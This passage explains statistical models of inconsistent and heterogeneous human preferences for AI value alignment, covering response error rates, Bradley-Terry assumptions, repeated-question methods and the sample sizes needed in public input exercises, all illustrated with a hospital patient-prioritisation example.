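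The simplest approach for the hospital is to ask some respondents the same questions again a few days later. When someone's answers differ, the developers can show them both and ask which one to use and why. The respondent might give a reason for the later answer, such as "I hadn't thought about people who can't get an early diagnosis," or explain that they misread the question the first time. If they still can't choose, the developers can record them as undecided or count half a vote for each objective.

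The developers should also keep the original answers, because only some respondents will have had a chance to revise theirs, and mixing revised answers with first answers would combine two different measurements. If the revised answers favour a different objective from the first ones, the result depends on how long people think, and the hospital should give all respondents the same time to reconsider before it acts on either result.

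## Models of inconsistent answers

Most surveys ask each question only once, so developers cannot see how often respondents would have changed their answers. They have to assume a pattern of errors instead. That assumption affects the value scores, the number of answers the survey needs and whose answers count most.

### A constant chance of error

In the simplest model, each respondent has a fixed preference on every question and gives the opposite answer with a constant probability t. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a constant error probability as an alternative to the inverse temperature.

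The model predicts that people will be equally stable on every question, but the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues contradict this. An error rate of 13 per cent fits the contested pairs in the second study but is more than ten times too high for the easy pairs.

The model can still describe a single question, with t as the error rate for that question. It then shows how many extra respondents the errors cost. Suppose that a share p of the public prefers life-years to longest wait. These people choose life-years with probability 1 − t, and the others choose it by mistake with probability t, so the share of answers for life-years is

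$$p(1-t) + (1-p)\,t = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2t)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Errors multiply the preference margin by 1 − 2t. As long as t is below one half, they bring the split closer to even but can't turn a minority into a majority.

Developers can estimate t by asking some people the same question twice. The error rate is one minus response stability, so repeat agreement is a = (1 − t)² + t². It follows that

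$$(1-2t)^2 = 1 - 4t + 4t^2 = 2a - 1$$

The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so errors multiply it by 1/(2a − 1)². The table applies this to the choice between life-years and longest wait, assuming that 60 per cent of people prefer life-years.

| Repeat agreement | Error rate | Split in the answers | Multiplier | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
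| 100% | 0 | 60–40 | 1 | 270 |
| 90% | 5% | 59–41 | 1.25 | 340 |
| 80% | 11% | 58–42 | 1.67 | 450 |
| 75% | 15% | 57–43 | 2 | 540 |
| 70% | 18% | 56–44 | 2.5 | 675 |
| 60% | 28% | 54–46 | 5 | 1,350 |

The multiplier applies only to a margin in people's preferences, but a pilot measures the margin in their answers, which errors have already shrunk. If the pilot split is 57–43, the ordinary formula gives about 540 answers, and doubling that figure would count the errors twice. The original calculation of 270 was also based on a 60–40 split in answers, so it needs no multiplier.

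Asking the same people repeatedly also removes the errors. If people give the same answer 75 per cent of the time when asked again, 270 people who each answer many times give as precise an estimate as 540 people who answer once.

### Eight experiments with a repeated question

Political scientists have measured this kind of error on questions much like an indirect comparison. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as candidates or housing developments, whose features the researchers assign at random. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with 3,289 new respondents. In each study, respondents answered five questions, then answered the first one again with the two profiles' positions swapped.

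Repeat agreement ranged from 73.0 to 80.7 per cent and averaged 77 per cent, even though the question was repeated only moments later and the researchers had dropped people who failed an attention check. Respondents did not seem to be answering from memory, since none of the 9,472 people across all the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question. Agreement of 77 per cent implies an error rate of about 13 per cent and a sample-size multiplier of 1.85.

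Conjoint studies usually report how much a feature changes the share of people who choose a profile. Errors shrink this effect by the same factor of 1 − 2t, so at 77 per cent agreement a study would report effects about 27 per cent too small. The correction has three steps:

1. Repeat one question at the end of the survey and calculate the repeat agreement, a.
2. Calculate the error rate, t = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.
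3. Subtract t from the observed share and divide the result by 1 − 2t. For the effect of a feature, only divide by 1 − 2t.

If 57 per cent of answers favour life-years and repeat agreement is 75 per cent, the corrected share is (0.57 − 0.146)/0.707, or 60 per cent. The correction magnifies sampling error along with the margin, so the hospital still needs just as many respondents. In simulations by Clayton and colleagues, the correction nearly always brought estimates closer to the truth overall, except when answers were split nearly evenly and error rates were unusually high.

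The researchers also found a way to correct old surveys that had no repeated question. They plotted how often people gave matching answers against the number of features that differed between two questions, then extended the line to zero differences. For all eight studies, this estimate was close to the agreement they had measured directly by repeating a question.

Errors are especially misleading in comparisons between groups. Suppose 70 per cent of both older and younger people prefer life-years, but when asked twice, 90 per cent of older people and only 70 per cent of younger people give the same answer. The survey will show 68 per cent support among older people and 63 per cent among younger people, a difference due entirely to errors. When Clayton and colleagues corrected 4,422 differences between groups, about 82 per cent grew, 12 per cent shrank and 5 per cent changed sign. In one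 of the eight studies, a gender difference of four percentage points in attitudes to immigrants who had previously entered without authorisation fell to half a point and was no longer significant.

However, the hospital should not apply one error rate to all its questions. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs, 99 per cent of answers favoured the same patient. Correcting that figure with an error rate of 13 per cent gives an impossible 117 per cent. It would be safer to repeat at least one easy question and one contested question, and to correct each kind with its own error rate.

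### Errors that depend on the value gap

The Bradley–Terry model allows for the difference between easy and contested questions. Under this model, the probability that a respondent chooses the option they value less is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,|v_A - v_B|}}$$

The stability of about 87 per cent on the contested kidney pairs corresponds to a β|v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>| of 1.9, and the 99 per cent on the easy pairs to 4.6. The model can therefore explain both results if the typical value gap was about 2.4 times as wide on the easy pairs.

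Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were more stable when a person's estimated value gap was larger, which supports the direction of this prediction better than its exact form. A straight line fitted to all six pairs puts stability at 86 per cent where the estimated gap is zero, whereas the model predicts that answers there are as random as coin tosses. Some of this discrepancy comes from errors in the estimated gaps, and some from fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens out, so it does not refute the model.

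Clayton and colleagues found almost no sign of the pattern. In one of their experiments, people who saw the same pairs of housing developments a week later were no more consistent when the two developments were very different. But very different options can still be close in value. One such pair was 12 homes, all affordable to people on low incomes, and 96 homes, none affordable to them. A respondent could easily find that choice harder than one between two similar developments. A pair can also be close in value for one person and far apart for another, and averages across people would hide this. Boerstler and colleagues' test is more direct because they estimated the gap in value for each person.

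Even when the gap is very wide, people sometimes click the wrong button. Developers can allow for this by combining the two models, with a small constant error rate ε:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \varepsilon + \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1+e^{-\beta(v_A - v_B)}}$$

Experiments with gambles have produced stronger evidence against the model. Pan (2022), in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, gave people the same pairwise choices repeatedly, and the results refuted the hypothesis that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. However, Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, warns that such experiments usually test two assumptions together, one about how people value gambles and one about how they make errors. If the assumption about values is wrong, the one about errors can look wrong too.

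Ryan discusses a condition that developers can check without knowing anyone's values. If people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Xing's example in an earlier section violates this condition. Life-years beat longest wait, and longest wait beat worst off by 88 to 12, so life-years should have beaten worst off by at least 88 to 12, but the split was only 60–40. No model in which choices depend only on value differences can produce those figures.

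Developers also need to know which model is right before correcting the answers. If people have fixed preferences and make errors at a constant rate, a 60–40 split in preferences can produce a 57–43 split in answers. If each choice instead reflects values that fluctuate from moment to moment, the 57–43 split needs no correction. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their correction would be a mistake if values fluctuate in this way. They consider this unlikely, partly because experiments show that people violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. By Ryan's argument, though, those violations may come from how people value risky options, in which case they would not show whether people make errors.

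### Why choices cannot separate values from noise

As the first section explained, we can estimate only the product of β and the value gap from choices. A respondent who chooses life-years over longest wait 60 per cent of the time could have a gap of 0.4 with β at 1, or a gap of 4 with β at 0.1. The second case would describe someone who has a strong preference but answers carelessly.

The same problem affects weights. If the model gives one respondent weights of 2 for life-years and 1 for waiting time, and gives another 4 and 2, the second person may care twice as much about both or may answer more consistently. The ratio of the two weights does not depend on β, so the developers can still conclude that both respondents make the same trade-off between life-years and waiting time.

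To separate values from noise, developers need questions for which they already know the values. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran simulations and a user study in which they told people which reward function to follow. Any departure from it was therefore an error, and they estimated β from those errors. They used four reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. The hospital could tell respondents to count each life-year as two points and each year of waiting as one, then ask which of two patients scores higher. This measures how carefully people apply somebody else's rule, and they may be more or less careful when they consult their own values.

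### What happens when the inverse temperature is wrong

A wrong β often does no harm, because the scores can stretch or shrink to compensate. It does harm when something else fixes the scale of the scores, such as a short list of candidate weights or a second kind of feedback.

Suppose the developers are considering two sets of weights that are initially equally likely. One set makes policy A better than policy B by 1 point, and the other makes it worse by 1 point. A respondent chooses A in six answers out of ten. If the developers assume a β of 0.4, the odds in favour of the first set become e<sup>0.8</sup> to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. If they assume a β of 3, the odds become e<sup>6</sup> to 1, or 99.8 per cent, so they will be almost certain after a six-to-four result. A β of 0.1 gives 55 per cent, which is overcautious but unlikely to lead to a rash decision.

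Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations. When simulated people answered noisily, assuming a β of 1 led to much worse results than estimating it, and the estimated β did nearly as well as the true one. The researchers also proved that if a person answers wrongly, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits the answers best whatever the assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β when there is no good estimate.

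### Near-unanimous choices

The Bradley–Terry model can also magnify small errors when people are almost unanimous, because of its product rule for the odds of different pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analysed what this rule implies for pairs that nobody compared directly. Their formula for how fast one prediction changes with another simplifies to

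$$\frac{\partial P_{AC}}{\partial P_{AB}} = \frac{P_{AC}\,(1-P_{AC})}{P_{AB}\,(1-P_{AB})}$$

where P<sub>AB</sub> is the probability of choosing A over B. The denominator is close to zero when almost everyone prefers A to B, so the ratio can be very large.

Suppose the hospital compares each rule only with the lottery, and finds that 99 per cent of people choose life-years over the lottery and 98 per cent choose longest wait over it. The model then predicts that 67 per cent would choose life-years over longest wait. Changing the first figure to 98.01 per cent would lower the prediction to 50 per cent, and changing it to 99.99 per cent would raise it to 99.5 per cent. (Xu and Kankanhalli use the same numbers and give the last prediction as about 96 per cent, but their formula gives 99.5.) With 200 answers, the difference between 99 and 98 per cent is two people, who may have clicked the wrong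 button.

To see whether trained AI systems behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli trained a small language model on artificial preferences about animals. In one dataset, dogs beat cats 99 per cent of the time. The researchers varied how often cats beat birds and included no comparisons of dogs with birds. Small changes in the training data sometimes moved the model's preference between dogs and birds from near 0 to near 100 per cent. Some of these jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, possibly because the model already had preferences among the animals.

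Developers can model near-unanimous preferences accurately and accept unstable predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences and get steadier predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the first approach may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow field. They also prove that models of rankings of three or more options are less sensitive than models of pairwise choices. In a survey with four objectives, asking about life-years and longest wait directly is easier.

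### People who differ in reliability

Some respondents answer more carefully than others, and developers can allow for this by giving each person a separate β or error rate. Clayton and colleagues found good evidence of such differences by running the same experiment about news articles on two samples and comparing repeat agreement. Repeat agreement in the two samples correlated at 0.85 for groups of respondents with the same personal characteristics, but at only 0.23 (not statistically significant) for particular pairs of articles. Younger, non-white and male respondents were often less consistent, although this varied between studies.

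Giving each person a fixed error rate for all questions is still too simple, because people in the kidney studies answered easy pairs much more consistently. A separate β for each person avoids this problem, because the chance of error then also depends on the value gap between the two options.

A Bradley–Terry model with a single β for everyone can fail even if each person follows the model exactly with their own β. Suppose everyone values A one point above B and B one point above C, but half the respondents have a β of 3 and the other half a β of 0.3. Then 76 per cent choose A over B and 76 per cent choose B over C. A single-β model fitted to these two figures predicts that 91 per cent will choose A over C, but only 82 per cent do.

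If people also want different things, the careful respondents get more influence. Suppose half the respondents value A one point above B and have a β of 3, while the other half value B one point above A and have a β of 0.3. The group is evenly divided, but 69 per cent of its answers favour A.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from ordinary training data in which several annotators judge each comparison. For every annotator, their method estimates the probability of answering "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true preference. It works as follows:

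1. Use the current estimates for the annotators to calculate how likely each true preference is for every comparison.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator gives each answer, and repeat both steps until the figures settle.
3. Average each annotator's chances of answering correctly to get a reliability score.
4. Drop comparisons where a tie is most likely, and give the rest more weight in training when the reliable annotators agree.

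Weighting annotators by their accuracy can overturn a majority vote. If three annotators who are right 55 per cent of the time choose A, and two who are right 90 per cent of the time choose B, the odds are about 44 to 1 in favour of B.

The researchers tested the method on two public data sets with over 10,000 comparisons each. It usually improved the trained models. In one case, a model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on difficult prompts rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 42.5 per cent, so the estimates seem to matter. Part of the gain may come from dropping contested comparisons, because the share counted as ties rose from 12 per cent in both data sets to 29 per cent in one and 32 per cent in the other. Some annotators got very low reliability scores only because they had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

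The main risk is that the method may treat a minority view as unreliable, because it assumes that every comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting answers, not a claim that only one answer is objectively correct, but the method still scores each annotator against it. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators favour life-years and 30 per cent favour the worst off, the two groups agree on half the questions, and nobody ever makes a mistake. The method will treat the majority's answers as true, so on questions without ties the majority will get a reliability of 100 per cent and the minority 50 per cent, the same as for random answers. Weighting the answers by these scores then turns the 70–30 split on the disputed questions into 82–18. The benchmark results can't show whether this happened, because they measure the overall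 quality of the model's answers, not whose preferences they follow.

Repeating a question can distinguish people who hold a minority view from people who answer at random, because the former give the same answer again and the latter often do not. But giving less weight to people who contradict themselves would still reduce the influence of younger and non-white respondents if they are less consistent, as they were in several of Clayton and colleagues' surveys. Correcting each group's figures separately for response errors avoids this. The correction restores the margin between answers that those errors had reduced, but it gives less consistent groups a larger standard error.

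### Preferences that drift

All the models so far assume that a person's values stay the same. In a simple model of drift, the value gap d changes a little between sessions:

$$d_{s+1} = d_s + u_s$$

Here s is the session number and u<sub>s</sub> is a random change. This model predicts that a person's answers will match less often as the time between them increases, whereas the other models predict that the match rate will stay the same.

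Preference drift does not seem necessary to explain most inconsistent answers. In Clayton and colleagues' eight studies, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time when asked the same question again within minutes. In a separate conjoint survey that repeated the question after a week, people gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, a rate no lower than in most of the eight studies.

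Drift is hard to detect with a few repeated questions. A respondent with a β of 1 and a value gap of 1.9 gives matching answers about 77 per cent of the time on the same day. If the gap then shifts by a typical amount of 1, more than half its size, agreement falls only to about 75 per cent. The kidney researchers therefore had to fit a model to all of a person's answers in each session to find the small drift described in the previous section.

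In a more extreme version, people's weights vary from one answer to the next. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002) compared several models using two groups of 46 people, who each answered 90 questions about gambles. The best-fitting model combined varying preferences with a constant chance of error, and errors became less frequent as people gained experience.

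If only the weights vary, people should never choose an option that is worse in every respect. This fits Boerstler and colleagues' results. In two of their three easy pairs, one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature, assuming people favour patients who are less obese and can work longer hours. Stability on those two pairs was above 99 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model also fits these results, because the differences between the patients were large. The hospital could distinguish the two models with a pair in which one patient is slightly better on every feature. People would often choose the worse patient under the Bradley–Terry model, but almost never if only the weights vary.

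### Preferences with cycles

A person may also lean towards A over B, B over C and C over A, however carefully they answer. No set of scores can represent this, so a model needs an extra term for each pair:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = v_A - v_B + c_{AB}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, where every c is zero, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. If the total stays far from zero over many repeats, scores alone can't explain the answers. The repeated questions in Boerstler and colleagues' study can't test for cycles because no patient appeared in more than one of the six pairs.

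Pukdee and colleagues showed that when developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to choices it cannot represent, enough data will lead to the fitted model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and averaged it over the pairs according to how often people compared each one. The fitted model therefore depends on how often the questionnaire presents each pair, as well as on the respondents.

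Suppose a respondent chooses life-years over longest wait 70 per cent of the time, longest wait over worst off 70 per cent of the time, and worst off over life-years 70 per cent of the time. If the developers ask about all three pairs equally often, the model gives the three rules equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. If they never ask about the last pair, it predicts that the respondent will choose life-years over worst off 84 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

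Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that more data does not remove this kind of error. They built two sets of choice probabilities with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, but only one set followed the model. After about 131,000 comparisons, the estimated scores were close to those values for both sets. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the other.

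Developers can sometimes anticipate a poor fit from how they made the options. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt arise independently, but warn that it may not fit when someone has written the better response by editing the worse one. The hospital has only four objectives, so it can check the fit more directly by asking about all six pairs and comparing each observed split with the model's prediction.

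## When respondents value different things

Pooled answers can point to the wrong objective even when every respondent follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and with the same inverse temperature. This happens when people disagree and some care much more than others. One might think that a large enough survey would solve the problem:

1. People are more likely to choose an objective the more they value it over the alternative.
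2. With enough respondents, the share of answers for A settles at the average probability of choosing A.
3. That average probability is above one half exactly when people value A more than B on average.
4. Enough single answers from enough people must therefore reveal which objective people value more on average.

The argument fails at step 3, because the average probability need not put two objectives in the same order as their average value.

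### An example with a strong minority

Suppose β is 4 and everyone's values lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Seventy per cent of people slightly prefer A, and thirty per cent strongly prefer B.

| Share of people | Value of A minus value of B | β times the difference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 30% | −0.75 | −3 | 4.7% |

The average difference in value between A and B is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.75 = −0.05, so people value B more on average. But A wins 0.7 × 73.1 + 0.3 × 4.7 = 52.6 per cent of the answers. Adding respondents makes the wrong result more likely. A wins a majority about two times in three with 100 respondents, 95 per cent of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

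The minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from an even split (45 percentage points against 23). The logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference shifts choices only slightly more than a fairly strong one. If people answered less carefully, with a β of 1, their choices would stay on the nearly straight part of the curve. B would then correctly rank first, with 51 per cent of the answers, but the developers would need about 25,000 answers to detect such a small lead.

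Single answers give the right order if people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that the majority of answers then favours the option with the higher average value. The values in the example are not symmetric, since most people are 0.30 above the average difference and the rest are 0.70 below it.

### Why better analysis cannot fix single answers

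In a second hypothetical population, everyone values A above B by 0.026, and respondents again choose A in 52.6 per cent of answers. If each person answers only once, the two populations produce the same pattern of answers, so no statistical method can tell them apart, even though B has the higher average value in the first and A in the second.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how serious this problem can be. In their construction, a small minority cares greatly about one option and everyone else mildly prefers all the others. With β at 4, suppose 10 per cent of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 90 per cent value A at 0 and every other option at 0.054. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the answers can't be used to identify A, even though its average value is 0.10 and that of each other option is 0.048.

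The researchers measure the loss as the best option's average value divided by the average value of whatever the method picks. With one answer per person and many options, no method can guarantee a ratio below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 2.07 when β is 4, and it grows roughly in proportion to β. It is a worst case and doesn't show how often real surveys come close to it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that anonymous answers cannot reveal average values, and credits two earlier papers with the same observation.

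### Asking the same people again

A second answer from each person adds information that new respondents can't provide. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. The difference between these rates measures lasting disagreement. Suppose two random people disagree 50 per cent of the time, and one person's two answers differ 30 per cent of the time. If 200 people answer twice, the margin of error on the 30 per cent is about 6 points, so developers can be confident that much of the disagreement is lasting, but they still don't know which objective has the higher average value.

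Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many answers per person would settle that. If p is one person's probability of choosing A, that person's value difference is

$$v_A - v_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[(2p-1) + \frac{p^2-(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{p^3-(1-p)^3}{3} + \dots\right]$$

The quantity p<sup>k</sup> is the chance that k answers in a row all favour A, so developers with d answers from a person can estimate the first d terms. The second term is always half the first, so a second answer cannot change which objective ranks first, but a third can.

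The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of one over the gap in average value. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better, because for any fixed d, some populations produce identical data but have opposite average preferences.

The most obvious method does much worse. It estimates each person's value difference by maximum likelihood, keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, and averages over people. For someone whose true difference is 1, the method cuts every overestimate back to 1 but leaves underestimates unchanged, so the average comes out too low. This bias shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of d, the number of answers per person, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. The method can therefore need d to grow in proportion to one over the squared gap.

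The next table applies the series to the 70–30 example and gives the number of people needed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting that B leads.

| Answers per person | Expected result | People needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leads by 0.013 | No number is enough | – |
| 8 | B leads by 0.002 | 305,000 | 2.4 million |
| 16 | B leads by 0.027 | 2,900 | 47,000 |
| 32 | B leads by 0.043 | 1,200 | 39,000 |
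| Exact values known | B leads by 0.050 | 880 | – |

With fewer than eight answers per person, A still appears to lead. Answers beyond that remove the remaining bias, but the developers would need about 880 people even if they knew everyone's exact values, because people differ so much. Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study collected up to 20 answers per pair from 52 people, which is enough answers per person for a problem like this but far too few people.

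Aiyer and Shao also offer a randomised method that asks most people only a few times. For each person, it draws a random number of answers, K, usually small, and estimates only the first K terms. It gives later terms extra weight because it reaches them less often. The average number of answers per person depends on β but not on the size of the gap. In the example, with a high enough limit on K, the method would need about 4,100 people averaging just under five answers each, or 19,000 answers in total. The developers can also stop asking a person once their answers differ, because all the later terms are then zero.

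### Experiments with the repeated-answer methods

Aiyer and Shao tested these methods on simulated comparisons of five AI models, with β at 1. In the population with the strongest disagreement and a smallest gap of 0.015, the simple method needed 512 answers per context (one user with one task), the series method needed 4, and the randomised method used 1.8 on average. When the gap was 0.002, the simple method needed 24,576, the series method needed 12, and the randomised method used 2.2 on average.

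However, in the same population, one answer was enough for all three methods when the gap was 0.02 or more. One answer was also enough with the real mix of prompts from Chatbot Arena. The methods needed repeated answers there only after the researchers reweighted the prompts to make the problem nearly as hard as they could. Single answers can therefore fail, but this may be uncommon.

"Enough" here means a method would get the order right with unlimited contexts. With 32 answers in each of 100,000 contexts from the hardest Arena mix, the series method recovered the full ranking in 60 per cent of simulations and the randomised method in 9 per cent. Chatbot Arena had fewer than three votes per user in the data Aiyer and Shao cite.

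### Memory, carefulness and a common scale

These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the extra answers add no information, and A will still seem to lead in the example. Gölz and colleagues allow for such correlation and show that their limit still applies to most standard voting rules when each person gives several answers. Spacing out the repeats and swapping the sides, as the kidney researchers did, makes people less likely to repeat an answer from memory. But many people in the second kidney study never changed their answer, even on a contested pair. When β is 4, the series method estimates a difference of 0.85 for anyone who gives the same answer 16 times, however strong their preference is.

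The developers must also know β, and it must be the same for everyone, because even repeated answers can't separate β from the value difference. If the minority are more careful, with a β of 12, their true difference is only 0.25, and A has the higher average value by 0.10. A leads whenever the minority's β is above 5.1, so the result depends on what the developers assume about each person's error.

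Even if the developers knew each person's values exactly, they would still have to compare them between people. Calculating B's lead of 0.05 means treating one person's 0.75 as three times another person's 0.25. If the developers instead give each person's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0, A leads by 0.40. Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average is the only way to combine values that gives a consistent ranking from preference data, and that unequal weights would need a strong justification. But equal weights mean little unless everyone's values are measured in the same unit. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average value is the right target. The hospital would have to decide that on ethical grounds before choosing its sample size.

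### Majority choice

A hospital that doesn't want to compare strengths of preference can ask which objective most people prefer. In the example, people prefer A by 70 to 30. With one answer per person, A's share is only 52.6 per cent, so the developers would need about 3,900 people for 90 per cent power. If they ask each person three times and count the most frequent answer, A's share rises to 57.7 per cent, and 440 people giving 1,320 answers are enough. Repeating the question helps more than adding respondents here because most of the errors come from the majority, whose preference is weak.

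When each respondent gives only one answer, the results can also hide which option most people prefer. If 55 per cent of people preferred A by 0.25 and 45 per cent preferred B by 0.75, A would get only 42 per cent of the answers.

With more than two options and unlimited data, a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers ranks the options by Borda count, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, rather than by pairwise majorities (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). This favours compromises that no group strongly objects to over options with narrow majority support. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of four answers, then calculated the Borda count. The top answer was only the second or third choice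 of every group, and a modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons put a different one on top.

Gölz and colleagues find that another voting rule, maximal lotteries, does better in the worst case. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the result more than half the time on average. Its ratio exactly matches their lower limit, 2.07 at a β of 4. They can guarantee only the square of that, about 4.3, for Borda count. However, a hospital might find it hard to defend picking its allocation rule by lottery.

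In an indirect survey, developers can fit weights that agree with as many answers as possible, instead of weights that match the probabilities. Aouad and colleagues prove that this approach recovers the ratios between the average weights if people's values are spread symmetrically. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real people, the method disagreed with the population's average preference on 8 per cent of choices, compared with 12 per cent for the standard fit. The method needs more data because its guaranteed error falls with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving that error takes eight times as many answers instead of the usual four.

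### Separate estimates for groups

If the developers know whether each respondent belongs to the majority or the minority, and everyone within each group has the same values, they don't need repeated answers. They can convert the 73.1 per cent and 4.7 per cent into value differences of 0.25 and −0.75, then weight these by group size. About 2,700 single answers would be enough to detect that B leads. The assumptions about β and a common scale still apply.

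In practice, developers don't start with groups of people who share the same values. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. When they do, averaging within a group defined by those traits causes the same problem as averaging over everyone.

Each group also needs its own full sample. Detecting a 60–40 split within one group takes about 270 answers, so if the group makes up 5 per cent of the public, a simple random survey needs about 5,400 respondents. Recruiting extra members of that group is much cheaper, but the developers then have to weight the answers when they calculate overall figures. Differences between groups are even harder to detect. If one group splits 55–45 and another 45–55, the developers need about 525 answers from each.

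### A set of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues propose representing disagreement with several weighted reward functions instead of averaging people's preferences. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options A and B, the functions that rank A above B hold a share of the total weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. If 60 per cent of the public prefer life-years to longest wait, functions with 60 per cent of the total weight should rank life-years higher.

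A small set of functions is enough for a good approximation. If the developers could draw k people at random and use each person's ranking, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true share. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even when the exact share for every pair is known. The researchers therefore build an approximate set one function at a time, and this set matched people's preferences better than the best possible single function did.

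This method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, but it does require several people to answer each pair. With five answers to an evenly split question, the observed share has a variance of 0.05, so even a perfect set will appear to be off by about 22 points. With 25 answers, the apparent error falls to 10 points.

The method also assumes that each person has a fixed preference, so it treats errors in people's answers as disagreement between them. In the 70–30 example, 70 per cent of people prefer A, but functions favouring A would get only 52.6 per cent of the weight if each person answered once. The developers could correct this by asking people some questions more than once. A chatbot can use a set of functions by showing several views or letting users choose one, but a hospital with one treatment and two patients still has to choose which patient to treat.

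### Whether a public exercise can support subgroup estimates

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 US adults voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on principles for a chatbot. They judged single statements rather than comparing them, but the sample-size problem is the same. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which doesn't match its totals.) After moderation, 275 statements remained, so each received at most 139 votes on average. If those votes were a random sample, the margin of error for a near-even statement would be about 8 percentage points.

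An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the stated 1,002. If votes split in the same proportion, an average statement had about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one. The margins of error would then be 10 and 14 percentage points, and 17 points for the difference between the groups. The algorithm formed the groups from these same votes, so the votes also exaggerate how much the groups differ.

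These group estimates mattered because the researchers multiplied the two groups' shares of agreement and chose the principles that scored above about 0.72. A statement with 85 per cent agreement in both groups would be right at that threshold. With 90 votes from one group and 49 from the other, its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the threshold for chance to decide whether they were chosen. The data support choosing widely popular principles but not drawing fine distinctions between the two groups.

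Estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. A group that made up a tenth of the sample would have about 14 votes per statement and a margin of error of 26 points. If all the participants had voted on the same 38 statements, the same total number of votes would have included about 100 from that group on each statement, with a margin of 10 points. That design would have collected far fewer ideas from the public.

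OpenAI's more recent exercise has the same difficulty. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for how a chatbot should answer sensitive prompts. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, each with about 17 participants. When a participant wrote a criterion, no one else rated it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third of the participants lived in the United States, so the other countries averaged about 37 participants each. For a typical prompt, most of those countries would have no respondent. Developers could combine prompts that raise the same issue, but with 37 people, an estimate of the share of a country's population that holds a given view would still have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

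## How errors in the estimate affect an AI system's choices

An estimate with a wide margin of error can be good enough to act on. An AI system uses value scores to choose between actions, so an error matters only if it changes the choice. For example, if the sickest patient on a waiting list has also waited longest, a system that confuses "worst off first" with "longest wait" will still choose the same patient.

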